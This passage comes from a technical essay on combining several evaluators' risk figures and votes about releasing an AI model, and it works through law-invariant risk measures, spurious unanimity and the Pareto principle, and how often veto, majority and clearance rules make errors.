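The parties can't lower the total further by betting, because a convex law-invariant measure never gives a figure below the expected loss, provided that "no release" has a figure of 0. Many plans can each have the same distribution as X, and so the same figure, while their average is almost a sure loss equal to X's expected loss. By convexity, the average can't have a higher figure than X, so X's figure is at least its expected loss. The same applies to each share, and the expected losses of the shares add up to that of the total.

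This requires convexity, which value-at-risk lacks. Even if parties that use value-at-risk agree on the probabilities, they can split a loss so that each party's value-at-risk is 0, as in the previous section. Under the linear pool, the probability of some harm is 5.7%, so six parties could each take the whole loss in a different sixth of the harmful cases, and each would then have only a 0.95% probability of bearing a loss.

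The total is law-invariant for many common measures, even non-convex ones, but Liu, Wang and Wei (2020) show in *Is the inf-convolution of law-invariant preferences law-invariant?* that this isn't true of all law-invariant rules. Two plans with the same distribution can give the parties different opportunities to split the loss at random. Suppose the state of the world is a random number between 0 and 1. Plan X loses this number. Plan Y loses twice the number, minus 1 if the result is above 1. Both losses are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The parties can work out the number from X's loss, but from Y's loss they can't tell whether it was in the lower or the upper half. They can therefore use the half as a coin toss when they split Y, and they have no such coin toss for X. If their rules give lower values to shares that only a separate coin toss can produce, Y will have a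 lower total than X. This can't happen with convex measures, because the parties can find a best split from the size of the total loss alone.

Evaluators usually have to approximate a distribution, for example by simulation, so they need a measure that doesn't understate the risk when applied to a close approximation. Gao and colleagues study *prudent* measures, for which the values of ever closer approximations can't converge to a number below the value of the loss itself. Expected shortfall is prudent, but expected loss is not. If an approximation wrongly includes a gain of 1 million with a probability of 0.01%, its expected loss is 100 too low. The error is the same for a gain of 10 million with a probability of 0.001%, so it can persist however unlikely the gain becomes. Gao and colleagues prove that the measure for the shared loss is prudent if both parties' measures are, but it may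 not be if one party uses expected loss.

### Can one rule respect two reference probabilities?

D and E assign different probabilities. A panel that wants to respect both might look for a rule that is law-invariant under D's probabilities and under E's. The panel would then give two plans the same figure whenever they had the same distribution of losses under either evaluator's probabilities.

The worst-case rule does not do this. Suppose D gives a hacking disaster and a biological disaster a probability of 0.5% each, while E gives them 1% and 0.1%. One plan loses 1,000 in the first disaster and another loses 1,000 in the second. Under D, both plans have the same distribution of losses, but the highest expected loss across D and E is 10 for the first plan and 5 for the second.

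In fact, no useful rule achieves it. Liebrich (2022), in *Are Reference Measures of Law-Invariant Functionals Unique?*, considers rules that are law-invariant under two different, finely divisible probability models. He proves the following for plans with finitely many possible losses:

- If the two models agree on which events are possible and the rule is monotone, a plan's figure depends only on its smallest and largest possible losses.
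- If the models disagree about which events are possible, the rule gives every plan the same figure.

The first result extends to plans with infinitely many possible losses if the rule is also lower semicontinuous, a continuity condition. Every monotone rule that satisfies the translation axiom meets this condition.

We can follow the main idea of the proof with D's and E's probabilities. To make these finely divisible, imagine that each of the three states consists of many smaller ones, and that D and E agree on the proportions within each state. Now compare plans that lose either 1,000 or nothing:

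1. The first plan loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. D gives this loss a probability of 0.1% and E gives it 1%.
2. The second plan loses 1,000 in one hundredth of every state, so both evaluators give the loss a probability of 1%. E sees the same distribution in both plans, so the rule must give them the same figure.
3. The third plan loses 1,000 in a catastrophe and in nine tenths of the serious incidents. D gives this loss a probability of 1%, as with the second plan, so the figure must again be the same. But E gives it 5.5%.

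The rule has already given the same figure to a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance of losing 1,000, by D's probabilities. Repeating the last two steps extends this to a 5.5% chance, then to 10.2% and 14.6%. After fifteen rounds the probability is above 50%, and more rounds bring it as close to 100% as one likes. So the rule gives the same figure to every probability of losing 1,000 strictly between 0% and 100%.

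Such steps exist whenever two finely divisible models differ. By Lyapunov's convexity theorem, the pairs of probabilities that the two models give to events form a convex set. This set contains every pair of equal probabilities, some pairs in which the first is higher, and some in which the second is higher. So for any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, some event has probability p under one model and slightly more than p under the other.

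The release in the worked case can cause losses of 0, 10 and 1,000. Lowering the middle loss to 0 gives one plan, and raising it to 1,000 gives another. Both plans lose either 0 or 1,000, and they have the same figure. The release's loss is between theirs in every state, so by monotonicity the release must have that figure too.

One remaining rule is the midpoint of the smallest and largest losses, which is 500 for the release, but it isn't convex. Suppose the world is divided into 100 events, and each of 100 plans loses 1,000 unless its own event occurs. All the plans have the same smallest and largest losses, so they have the same figure. An equal mixture of them loses 990 for certain, so by convexity their common figure is at least 990. With more events, this lower limit approaches 1,000. The only convex risk measure left is therefore the largest possible loss (again assuming that "no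 release" has a figure of 0).

This measure would block any release that could cause a catastrophe, however improbable. A panel might therefore also require the figure to approach zero as the probability of the loss does. Liebrich proves that a slightly more general version of this condition leaves only rules that give every plan the same figure.

### Why three states are not enough

The original worked case is not finely divisible, because it has only three indivisible states. Under D's probabilities, no two different sets of states have the same total probability, and the same is true under E's and G's. Under each of the three, two plans therefore have the same distribution of losses only if they have the same loss in every state. The worst-case rule is thus law-invariant under all three, but only because every rule is. Liebrich gives a similar example with three states whose probabilities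 are 1/4, 1/3 and 5/12.

This does little to avoid the theorem, though, because the panel may also have to judge plans that depend on a random number generator, such as a release to randomly chosen customers. The evaluators can all agree on the generator's probabilities, and its output can divide every state as finely as needed. In that case, the theorem applies even if the evaluators distinguish only three kinds of outcome.

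Liebrich also draws a conclusion about risk sharing. Under the theorem's conditions, D's probabilities can serve equally well as a reference for E's measure only if E's measure depends on nothing but the extreme losses. Otherwise, the disagreement between the two parties is not merely apparent in this sense.

### Working out the reference probability

Since most law-invariant measures have only one finely divisible reference probability, an outsider may be able to work it out. Liebrich and Wang (2026), in *Eliciting Reference Measures of Law-Invariant Functionals*, imagine a regulator who prescribes expected shortfall but doesn't know, or can't trust, the probabilities a bank uses to calculate it.

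Suppose a plan loses 1 in some event and nothing otherwise. If the event's probability is no higher than the stated share of worst cases, the expected shortfall is the probability divided by that share. For a catastrophe in D's model, this is 0.1% / 1% = 0.1, and the regulator can multiply it by 1% to recover D's probability of 0.1%. A serious incident in E's model has a probability of 5%, so the expected shortfall is already at its maximum of 1 and the method doesn't work directly. The regulator would have to divide the incident into at least five parts, each with a probability of at most 1%, and add up their probabilities.

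Liebrich and Wang prove that a more general method based on the same idea can recover the reference probability of many law-invariant measures. Value-at-risk needs a modified method. If nobody knows whether a rule is law-invariant, the method may identify the only probability model that could be its reference, which leaves just one model to test. Liebrich and Wang stress that their results are theoretical and don't provide an algorithm. Still, an evaluator that submits risk figures for enough plans may reveal more of its model than it intended.

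### The collapse to the mean

Another difficulty can arise even if everyone accepts the same reference probability. Suppose insurers trade contracts that transfer a loss of 1,000 if an event with a probability of 1% occurs. Each contract has a market price of 15, and the panel wants its risk measure to match that price. Each contract that takes on the loss should raise a plan's figure by 15, and each that passes it on should lower the figure by 15, however many contracts are traded.

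If the measure is law-invariant and prices a contract that loses 1,000 with a probability of 1% at 15, it must give the same price to a contract with that loss on any other event with a probability of 1%. All possible outcomes can be divided into 100 such events. Anyone who takes on all 100 contracts is certain to lose 1,000, so by the translation axiom the measure must price them together at 1,000. But adding up their separate prices gives 100 × 15 = 1,500. The only price per contract that avoids the contradiction is 10, the expected loss, so the measure cannot add a margin for caution.

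This is an instance of the *collapse to the mean*. A rule is linear along a payoff if multiplying the payoff by any number, positive or negative, multiplies its figure by the same number. *Law-invariant functionals that collapse to the mean* (Bellini, Koch-Medina and colleagues, 2021) proves that if a convex law-invariant rule satisfies a continuity condition and is linear along even one uncertain payoff with a nonzero mean, every plan's figure is a fixed multiple of its expected loss plus a constant. If the rule also satisfies the translation axiom, this holds even when the payoff's mean is zero. For a risk measure that gives "no release" a figure of 0, every plan's figure is then its expected loss.

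The proof has three steps. First, law invariance makes the rule linear along every payoff with the same distribution as the first one. Second, combinations of these payoffs can approximate any plan, so continuity makes the rule linear everywhere. Third, a linear rule gives each event a fixed weight, and law invariance requires equally probable events to have equal weights. The weights are therefore proportional to the probabilities, so the figure is a multiple of the expected loss.

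Castagnoli, Maccheroni and Marinacci found an early version of the result in 2004, in response to a proposal to price insurance and financial derivatives by the same law-invariant rules. Bellini and colleagues explain the conflict by noting that prices in an ideal financial market are expected values under a "risk-neutral" probability, which generally differs from the probability people use to predict events. Similarly, in the market in catastrophe bets described earlier, the price of a promise to pay 1,000 settled at 3.75, while the expected payment under the linear pool is 5.33. A panel that uses a finely divisible version of the linear pool as its reference can't match that price with any convex law-invariant risk measure.

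The scaling axiom alone doesn't make coherent measures collapse, because it covers only positive multiples. D's expected shortfall for the release is 109. If D could reverse the release, gaining 10 in a serious incident and 1,000 in a catastrophe, the expected shortfall would be 0, not −109. Bellini and colleagues (2018) describe this gap as a difference between buying and selling prices. For a coherent law-invariant measure, either every uncertain payoff has such a gap or none does.

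A rule that isn't convex can still collapse to the mean. Liebrich (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on the Collapse to the Mean for Law-Invariant Functionals*, derives the known results from a weaker condition than convexity, which is that the rule never gives a lower figure to the more spread-out of two losses with the same mean. If a panel adopts the lower of two convex law-invariant figures, its rule meets this condition but is generally not convex.

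The 2026 paper also discusses an earlier theorem by Liebrich and Munari about rules that satisfy the translation axiom and never give a lower figure to a loss that is larger or more spread out. If such a rule also meets a continuity condition and gives "no release" a figure of 0, then it must be expected loss whenever one fair bet (a bet with a mean of zero) has a figure no higher than 0 at every stake. A panel that accepts one fair bet at every stake therefore can't add caution for the spread of any other loss.

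Value-at-risk is law-invariant and doesn't collapse, but for a bad reason. At the 1% level, a loss of 1,000 with probability 0.1% has a value-at-risk of 0, and so does any positive or negative multiple of it. The measure is linear along this payoff because the payoff is too rare to affect it. This is possible because value-at-risk can be lower for a more spread-out loss.

A panel can avoid the collapse by giving a developer less than full credit for insurance at the market price, or by dropping law invariance for some events.

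### Trusting only some of the probabilities

Full law invariance requires the panel to trust the reference probability for every event. Shen and colleagues point to the 2008 financial crisis, when questionable probabilities of mortgage defaults led companies to underestimate their losses and hold too little capital. They propose *partial law invariance*, which applies only to plans whose losses depend on events with well-established probabilities. Two such plans must have the same figure if their losses have the same distribution, but this isn't required of other plans.

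For example, suppose long records show that a service outage has a probability of 1%. The panel's reference probability for a hacking disaster is also 1%, but the panel considers anything from 0.5% to 2% plausible. Either event would cause a loss of 1,000. If the panel rates each event by its highest expected loss across the plausible models, the outage is rated 10 and the hacking disaster 20. The two losses have the same distribution under the reference probability, but the panel has a good reason to treat them differently.

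Shen and colleagues characterise all coherent measures with this property, under a continuity condition. As before, the measure is the worst expected loss over a set of probability models. Among the well-established events, the set must not single out any event beyond what its probability justifies. One can build such a measure by taking the probability models behind expected shortfall for the well-established events and extending each to the remaining events in all the ways the panel finds plausible. The result equals expected shortfall for plans that depend only on well-established events and can be more cautious for other plans.

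The panel may also trust its probabilities for each of two hazards but not know how often the hazards occur together. It can then require law invariance for plans that depend on only one of them, without requiring it for plans that depend on both.

### Using all the evaluators' distributions together

Another way to weaken the requirement is to compare plans under all the evaluators' models at once. A rule is *scenario-based* if it gives two plans the same figure whenever their losses have the same distribution under every model in a given set. Shen and colleagues credit this concept to Wang and Ziegel. If the set contains D's, E's and G's models, two plans with the same distribution under D's model alone can have different figures. The worst-case rule meets this weaker requirement if each evaluator uses a law-invariant measure.

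A panel with a scenario-based rule can work from one loss distribution per evaluator for each plan. Some of the combining rules discussed so far allow this and others don't:

| Rule | What each evaluator must submit |
|---|---|
| Highest, average or median figure | Its loss distribution, or just its figure |
| Risk measure applied to the linear pool | Its loss distribution |
| Risk measure applied to the logarithmic pool | Its probability for every state |
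| Sharing under different probabilities | Its probability for every state |

The linear pool needs only the evaluators' loss distributions because it averages them. The logarithmic pool needs more because, as shown earlier, merging states with the same loss can change its result.

Scenario-based rules are also partially law-invariant. Shen and colleagues prove that these rules are fully law-invariant for any group of events independent of everything the models disagree about. The outputs of the random number generator are one such group.

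Liebrich's 2022 paper examines when a scenario-based rule can also be law-invariant under one additional probability model, such as a pool. The result covers risk measures that are non-linear pools, including expected shortfall, and assumes that the additional model rules out an event exactly when all the evaluators do. Unless the measure depends only on the extreme losses, the additional model must give equal probabilities to any two events that each evaluator considers equally likely. The linear pool does this, but the logarithmic pool doesn't. In the earlier example of a hacking and a biological disaster, both evaluators give a 10% probability to "either disaster" and to an event made up of one tenth of every state, but the logarithmic pool gives 6.25% to the first and 10% to the second. Liebrich leaves open whether the result extends to other kinds of risk measure.

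## Unanimous approval for conflicting reasons

A panel that sees only each evaluator's distribution of losses doesn't know which states the evaluator fears. Two evaluators could submit the same distribution and both approve a release, even if one fears the states the other hopes for. Economists use the term *Pareto principle* for the seemingly obvious rule that a group must prefer one option to another if every member does. Under this rule, the panel must approve any release that all its members approve, even when their reasons conflict.

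The principle causes no difficulty when evaluators share one scale of losses and differ only in their probabilities, because the linear pool then respects unanimity, as shown earlier. Problems arise when they also value the outcomes differently.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered people who value outcomes differently but agree on every probability. Suppose each member of a panel minimises expected loss on their own scale, and the panel minimises expected loss on a scale of its own. If the panel is indifferent between two plans whenever all its members are, then its loss for each outcome must be a weighted sum of the members' losses, plus a constant. For example, if one member counts a catastrophe as 400 and another counts it as 1,000, a panel that averages their losses counts it as 700.

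The proof resembles earlier ones. If two plans have the same expected loss for every member, the panel must be indifferent between them, so its expected loss depends only on the members' expected losses. If a coin toss decides between two plans, everyone's expected loss, including the panel's, is the average of their expected losses for the two plans. The function that gives the panel's expected loss from the members' therefore preserves averages, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

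So when everyone agrees on the probabilities, a panel can respect every unanimous preference by averaging its members' losses.

### Approval for opposite reasons

Now suppose that two evaluators, A and B, disagree about both probabilities and values. After a model's release, governments will either regulate AI strictly or relax their rules. A wants strict rules, B wants looser rules, and each thinks the outcome it wants is 90% likely. Each assigns a loss of −1 (a gain of 1) to the outcome it wants, a loss of 5 to the other outcome, and a loss of 0 to withholding the model.

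| | Strict rules | Looser rules | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's loss (A's probability) | −1 (90%) | 5 (10%) | −0.4 |
| B's loss (B's probability) | 5 (10%) | −1 (90%) | −0.4 |
| Total loss | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both expect a gain of 0.4, so both approve. But whatever happens, one of them will gain 1 and the other will lose 5, for a net loss of 4. This net loss doesn't depend on any probability, so a panel that adds up the losses can't justify the release with better probability estimates or a different risk measure.

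A approves only if the probability of strict rules is at least five sixths, and B approves only if it is at most one sixth. If they agreed on any probability, at least one of them would refuse. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of unanimous approval *spurious unanimity*.

The gains and losses come from a duel in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004). Two gentlemen each count winning as a gain of 1 and dying as a loss of 5. Each is at least 85% sure that he will win, so both would rather fight than back down.

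Evaluators can agree for conflicting reasons even when their wishes aren't opposed. Suppose the developer (D) and the outside evaluator (E) keep their probabilities from the worked case, but D assigns a catastrophe a loss of 4,000 and E assigns it 400. D's expected loss is 0.1 + 4 = 4.1 and E's is 0.5 + 4 = 4.5, so both approve the release under an allowance of 5. D approves because it considers a catastrophe very unlikely, and E because it considers a catastrophe less harmful than D does. If the panel averages their probabilities and their losses separately, it gets an expected loss of 0.03 × 10 + 0.0055 × 2,200 = 12.4 and refuses the release. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler credit Howard Raiffa with an example like this, in which all the experts prefer one option but the averages favour the other. Raiffa thought the group should follow the averages.

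### The impossibility results

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, looked for a rule that would let a group decide by expected utility, as its members do. They imposed three conditions:

- The group's probabilities depend only on its members' probabilities, and its values only on its members' values.
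- If all the members have the same beliefs, the group adopts them.
- The group never chooses an option when all its members would prefer another.

They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs meets these conditions, which means that the group copies one member's probabilities.

Groups don't always keep beliefs separate from values. The economist Christian Gollier showed in 2007 that groups who share risks efficiently act on probabilities that lean towards those of their more risk-tolerant members. But Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar result without assuming separation. He considered a single set of members, each with one probability model and one scale of values, and required the group to have one of each too. If the members' beliefs and values are varied enough, the Pareto principle forces the group to adopt one member's probabilities or one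 member's values. No rule satisfies a stronger version of the principle, which also requires the group to prefer an option that one member prefers and nobody opposes.

In the regulation example, Harsanyi's theorem implies that the panel must use a weighted sum of A's and B's losses. Suppose it gives A's losses 20 times the weight of B's. Now take a release with the same effects on A but 20 times the effects on B, who would lose 100 under strict rules and gain 20 under looser ones. A's expectation is unchanged and B expects a gain of 8, so both still approve. But the panel refuses, because its weighted loss is 80 under either set of rules (−20 + 100 under strict rules, 100 − 20 under looser ones). One can construct such a release for any two positive weights, so a panel that always respects unanimity must give one of the evaluators no weight.

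This argument uses unanimity twice. The panel first respects unanimous approval where everybody agrees on the probabilities, which leads to the weighted sum. It then does the same where A and B approve for opposite reasons. The second use causes the problem, and Mongin points out that the impossibility proof needs both kinds of case.

Cases like this aren't rare. Mongin shows that if two people rank two outcomes in opposite ways and their probabilities are finely divisible, any difference in their probabilities is enough to produce one. For example, suppose D gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and E gives it 1%. D then gives a probability of about 49.8%, and E about 50.2%, to the event that either a catastrophe happens or a random number between 0 and 100 is below 49.7. Suppose also that E wants outcome X, D wants outcome Y, and a plan leads to X if the event happens and to Y if it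 doesn't. Both will prefer this plan to the reverse plan.

### Why agreement needs common reasons

In Mongin's example, the people of a poor, traditional country all want a bridge to a rich neighbour. Some hope it will end their backward way of life. Others believe it will bring a little convenience and leave their way of life intact. Mongin thinks an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a case for funding the bridge.

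He argues that a preference alone gives an observer no reason to share it. The observer has to look at people's reasons, and if these contradict one another, the Pareto principle offers no way to choose between them. The observer may still support the bridge, but only by taking a side on whose reasons are right.

Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor better off. The cynics welcome the first effect and regret the second, while the sentimentalists feel the reverse. Both groups may support the bridge if each cares more about the effect it likes. People can therefore agree on the probabilities and still not share reasons for their choice.

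### Restricting the principle to agreed probabilities

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply unanimity only to plans whose outcomes depend on events that everyone gives the same probability. They prove that a panel satisfies this restricted condition exactly when its probabilities are a linear combination of its members' probabilities and its values are a linear combination of their values. In the regulation example, the condition doesn't require approval, because A and B disagree about the probability of strict rules. With equal weights, the panel puts that probability at 50%, expects a loss of 4 and refuses approval.

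The panel is no longer guaranteed to approve a plan its members unanimously favor if they dispute the probabilities, as they probably do for most AI releases. But if no weight is negative, the panel still follows its members' unanimous preferences when they share the same values. The condition allows negative weights and a dictator, so a panel that wants to exclude these has to add further requirements.

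*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the restriction can also preserve agreement that the evaluators would abandon if they shared their evidence. Suppose D and E assess the earlier safeguard, which fails exactly when its two switches are in different positions. D has seen that the first switch is up, and E has seen that the second is down. Both give failure a probability of 50%, so both expect to lose 5 under a plan that loses 10 if the safeguard fails, and they prefer that plan to a sure loss of 6. The restricted condition applies, so the panel also prefers the plan, even though the safeguard is certain to fail. The panel could have worked this out from the evaluators' full probability models, because D rules out every state in which the first switch is down and E rules out every state in which the second is up.

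### Robust social decisions

*Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) lets each person hold a set of probability models and counts only *unambiguous* preferences, which hold under every model in the set. If people's values are varied enough and the group must respect all such unanimous preferences, it may use only models that every member with a positive weight considers plausible. In the paper's example, the French government thinks the chance of 4°C of warming under a climate policy is 10% to 50%, while the British government thinks it is 40% to 60%. The European Commission must then use probabilities between 40% and 50%.

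A and B have no model in common, so under this principle the panel has to ignore one of them. Sharing a model would not make their approval genuine, because at least one of them would then withhold it. A approves unambiguously only if all its probabilities of strict rules are at least five sixths, and B only if all of its own are at most one sixth.

When people have no model in common, Danan and colleagues weaken the principle so that the group must respect unanimity only if everyone values the possible outcomes on the same scale. The group must then use weighted averages of its members' models, which here means probabilities between 10% and 90%. If the panel weights A's and B's losses equally, the release has an expected loss of 4 at every probability in this range, so the panel refuses it.

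This repair leaves the choice among the permitted probabilities largely open. The panel could adopt A's 90% alone or keep the whole range from 10% to 90%. If it keeps the range, it may be unable to rank some plans. For example, if everyone valued the release as A does, its expected loss would range from −0.4 to 4.4, and the panel could not tell whether withholding it, with a loss of 0, was better. Danan and colleagues show that virtually any consistent way to complete the ranking scores each plan by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected loss. The weight reflects the panel's caution and may differ from plan to plan.

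The worst-case rule always produces a ranking, but Danan and colleagues report that with such cautious decision rules the conflict can return even if people have identical beliefs. Suppose A and B both think the probability of strict rules could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Under one plan, A loses 10 if the rules become strict and B loses 10 if they become looser. Each has a highest expected loss of 9, so both would rather accept a sure loss of 8, but A is preparing for a 90% chance of strict rules and B for a 10% chance. The plan's total loss is always 10, while the two sure losses add up to 16. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves another impossibility result for a general class of preferences.

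### Reserving judgment

An evaluator with several probability models may be unable to conclude that either of two options is at least as good as the other. Kurata and Nakamura (2025) argue in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* that a group should not ignore this inability to compare options. They propose that if no member can conclude that one option is at least as good as another, the group should not conclude it either.

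This principle is very restrictive. Suppose again that A and B both consider any probability of strict rules from 10% to 90% plausible. Each one's expected loss from the original release then ranges from −0.4 to 4.4. Neither can conclude that withholding the model is at least as good as releasing it, because A would expect to gain from the release if strict rules were 90% likely, and B would if they were only 10% likely. So the panel may not conclude it either, even though the release has a total loss of 4 in both states. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when people's values are varied enough, one person's values must determine the group's unless everyone with a positive weight has the same single probability model.

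Kurata and Nakamura revise the principle so that it applies only to outcomes that everyone values alike. The panel's set must then contain a weighted average of any models chosen one from each evaluator. Suppose A puts the probability of strict rules at 60% to 80% and B puts it at 20% to 30%, and both count strict rules as a gain of 30 and looser rules as a loss of 70. Neither can conclude that releasing the model is at least as good as withholding it. Danan and colleagues' condition would allow the panel to adopt 80%, expect a gain of 10 and approve. Kurata and Nakamura's condition prevents this because the panel's set must contain a probability between 30% and 60%, and any probability in that range gives an expected loss.

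In the original example, the panel can meet the repaired condition by using the 50% from the linear pool, and it then refuses the release. To meet the condition, though, the panel must keep every model that all its members consider plausible. If there are several, it may again need a separate rule to complete its ranking. The completed ranking generally violates the repaired condition, though Kurata and Nakamura consider the two compatible in a weaker sense.

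### Shared values and different expertise

In *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, Hill (2012) assumes that all the experts and the decision-maker share one scale of values, so their values can't conflict. A and B don't share one, so his result does not apply to them. If B adopted A's losses, B would expect a loss of 4.4 and refuse approval, and they would no longer agree.

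For evaluators who do share a scale and use the maxmin rule, Hill gives a simpler foundation for taking the highest weighted average over a set of weightings. Crès and colleagues had derived this rule from a Pareto condition stronger than ordinary unanimity. Hill replaces that condition with ordinary unanimity and the requirement that the panel's figure for a plan depend only on the evaluators' figures for it. The median meets both requirements, but Hill's theorem excludes it because the panel must also use the maxmin rule, whatever the evaluators' sets of models. The theorem also requires at least three states, since with two, the midpoint of the highest and lowest figures would also meet the conditions. Hill proves a similar result for variational preferences, where the panel gives each weighting a penalty.

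Even with shared values, people can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. In an earlier example, two evaluators gave "some harm" a probability of 10%, but one assigned 9% to a hacking disaster and 1% to a biological one, and the other did the reverse. The linear pool keeps the 10%. But if the first evaluator is an expert on hacking and the second on biology, a panel might trust each on their own subject, which gives 9% + 9% = 18%. In *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, Hill (2026) develops a rule that combines people's confidence in their beliefs and can account for these differences in expertise. The rule replaces ordinary unanimity with a condition that respects agreement reached through compromise.

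Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, gives up more of the Pareto principle so that the group can also update its beliefs consistently. He combines values arithmetically and probabilities geometrically, using the logarithmic pool. For A and B, this pool also gives 50%, so the panel refuses. But the earlier example of hacking and biological disasters showed that a panel using it can accept a release that all its members refuse, even when they agree on the losses.

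### Asking evaluators to exchange beliefs

A panel can test an agreement without choosing among these theories by asking each evaluator whether they would still approve if another evaluator's probabilities were right. Kurata and Nakamura credit this test to Billot and Qu and extend it to evaluators with several models. A would expect a loss of 4.4 under B's probabilities, and B would expect the same loss under A's, so their agreement fails the test.

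The no-betting criterion of Gilboa and colleagues, which separates bets from real risk sharing, is easier to pass than the exchange test. It requires only that some shared probability model could justify everyone's approval. A and B fail this test too, but D and E pass it in the example where D counts a catastrophe as a loss of 4,000 and E counts it as 400. Under D's probabilities, D's expected loss is 4.1 and E's would be 0.5, both within the allowance of 5. D and E fail the exchange test because D would expect a loss of 40.5 under E's probabilities.

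For a release that could harm the public, the exchange test seems safer. D's approval depends entirely on E being wrong about the probability of a catastrophe, and their agreement doesn't make that more likely. The test still allows small differences in values. If D and E counted a catastrophe as a loss of 400 and 450 respectively, both would approve using either set of probabilities, because the highest of the four expected losses would be exactly 5.

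### Overruling unanimous experts

It may still seem arrogant for a public body to refuse a release that every expert has approved, since a body that can dismiss any agreement as spurious can do whatever it likes. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler have a related worry that if the impossibility results meant no rule could represent everyone, a ruling party might feel entitled to ignore the minority. They think their theorem counters that excuse because it shows how a group can take everyone's beliefs and values into account.

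They claim only that the gentlemen's agreement does not justify the duel, not that the duel should not take place. Similarly, a public body may approve the release for good reasons of its own, but the approval of two evaluators whose reasons contradict each other does not justify it. To guard against abuse, the body could be required to name the probabilities and losses on which the evaluators disagree.

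The objection also treats two sources of authority as one. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, under which a decision is legitimate because the people made it, whatever their preferences were. Citizens who unanimously vote for a bridge may be entitled to have it. Evaluators who advise on a risk to other people have no such right to decide, so their approval should count only as far as their reasons support it.

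The experts have a much stronger case if they agree on both probabilities and values, but even then they can all be wrong in a way that an observer can detect. In Mongin's example, 10% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Someone who has drawn white thinks there is only a 10% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even, because the other person would also have to draw white. Someone who has drawn black thinks the chance is 90%. If both report 10%, both must have drawn white, so the number is even, but the linear pool would still give 10%. They would correct themselves if they heard each other's reports, so a public body should let experts compare their estimates before it relies on their agreement.

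A decision-maker may also doubt the experts as a group. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) considers experts who all put the same value on an option but hold widely different beliefs. Their disagreement may lead the decision-maker to distrust the value they agree on and choose a safer option. The paper finds unanimity conditions more plausible when the decision-maker has enough confidence in the panel.

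The problem also affects unanimous refusals. If the gains and losses in the regulation example changed sign, A and B would both refuse a release that was certain to produce a total gain of 4. A body that overruled them would need to be confident that it had measured and weighted their losses correctly, since the release would still leave one of them worse off.

Evaluators can even agree on a decision procedure for conflicting reasons. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters want to approve a proposal and others want to reject it, and each side believes that more than two thirds of the voters share its view. Both sides support a two-thirds rule because each expects to win under it.

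## Votes, vetoes and thresholds

Sometimes evaluators give only a yes or a no. In the worked case with an allowance of 8, only the outside evaluator (E) would vote against release. The model would pass under majority rule but not under a rule that lets any evaluator block release. When all evaluators use the same allowance, majority rule gives the same decision as the median, and the blocking rule gives the same decision as the worst-case rule. Majority voting therefore also fails convexity. With votes, one can also compare rules by how often they make each kind of mistake.

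### How often each rule errs

Suppose three evaluators each judge whether a model is safe or dangerous, and each is wrong 20% of the time in either case, independently of the others. If any one of them can block the release, a dangerous model passes only when all three are wrong, which happens 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. A safe model passes only when all three are right, which happens 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, so the panel blocks 48.8% of safe models.

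If three evaluators are each wrong 20% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong when at least two of them are. The probability of this is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%, both for passing a dangerous model and for blocking a safe one. If any one evaluator can clear a model, the panel passes 48.8% of dangerous models and blocks 0.8% of safe ones. These two percentages are reversed if any one evaluator can block a model.

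*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies this trade-off for companies choosing investment projects. In a committee, all members judge each project, and the project goes ahead if enough of them approve. In a hierarchy, each level passes on only the projects it approves, so a project needs approval from every level. In a polyarchy, any unit can approve a project by itself.

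A hierarchy makes the same decisions as a committee that requires unanimity, but with fewer evaluations. If each evaluator has an error rate of 20%, a three-level hierarchy needs 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24 evaluations on average for a dangerous model, because the first evaluator usually stops it, and 2.44 for a safe one. A three-member committee always needs three. However, its members can work at the same time, which matters if a company gives outsiders only a few weeks with a model.

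### How the costs select a rule

Each evaluator is four times as likely to be right as wrong. A vote for release therefore divides the odds that the model is dangerous by 4, and a vote against multiplies them by 4. Three votes for release divide the odds by 64, while two votes for and one against divide them by only 4.

Whether the votes justify a release depends on what was at stake before them:

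stakes = (probability of danger × harm from releasing a dangerous model) / (probability of safety × harm from withholding a safe model)

The panel should release the model if the votes bring this ratio below 1.

| Stakes before the vote | Best rule |
|---|---|
| Below 1/64 | Release whatever the votes |
| 1/64 to 1/4 | Any one can clear |
| 1/4 to 4 | Majority |
| 4 to 64 | Any one can block |
| Above 64 | Withhold whatever the votes |

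Suppose releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as withholding a safe one. If 1% of such models are dangerous, the stakes are about 1 and majority rule is best. If 10% are dangerous, the stakes are 11 and any one evaluator should be able to block the release. If 10% are dangerous and releasing one is 1,000 times as bad as withholding a safe model, the stakes are 111, and even three approvals from evaluators of this accuracy don't justify a release.

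Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that the best rule requires more approvals when bad projects are more common or more costly. They also show that when evaluators' two error rates are equal, the best rule moves towards a majority as the evaluators become more accurate. With error rates of 5%, each vote changes the odds by a factor of 19. Majority rule is therefore best for any stakes from 1/19 to 19, so high stakes alone don't justify a veto.

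### Shared mistakes

The Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability above 50%, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the number of voters grows. If each voter is wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time with three voters, 5.8% with five and 1.2% with eleven.

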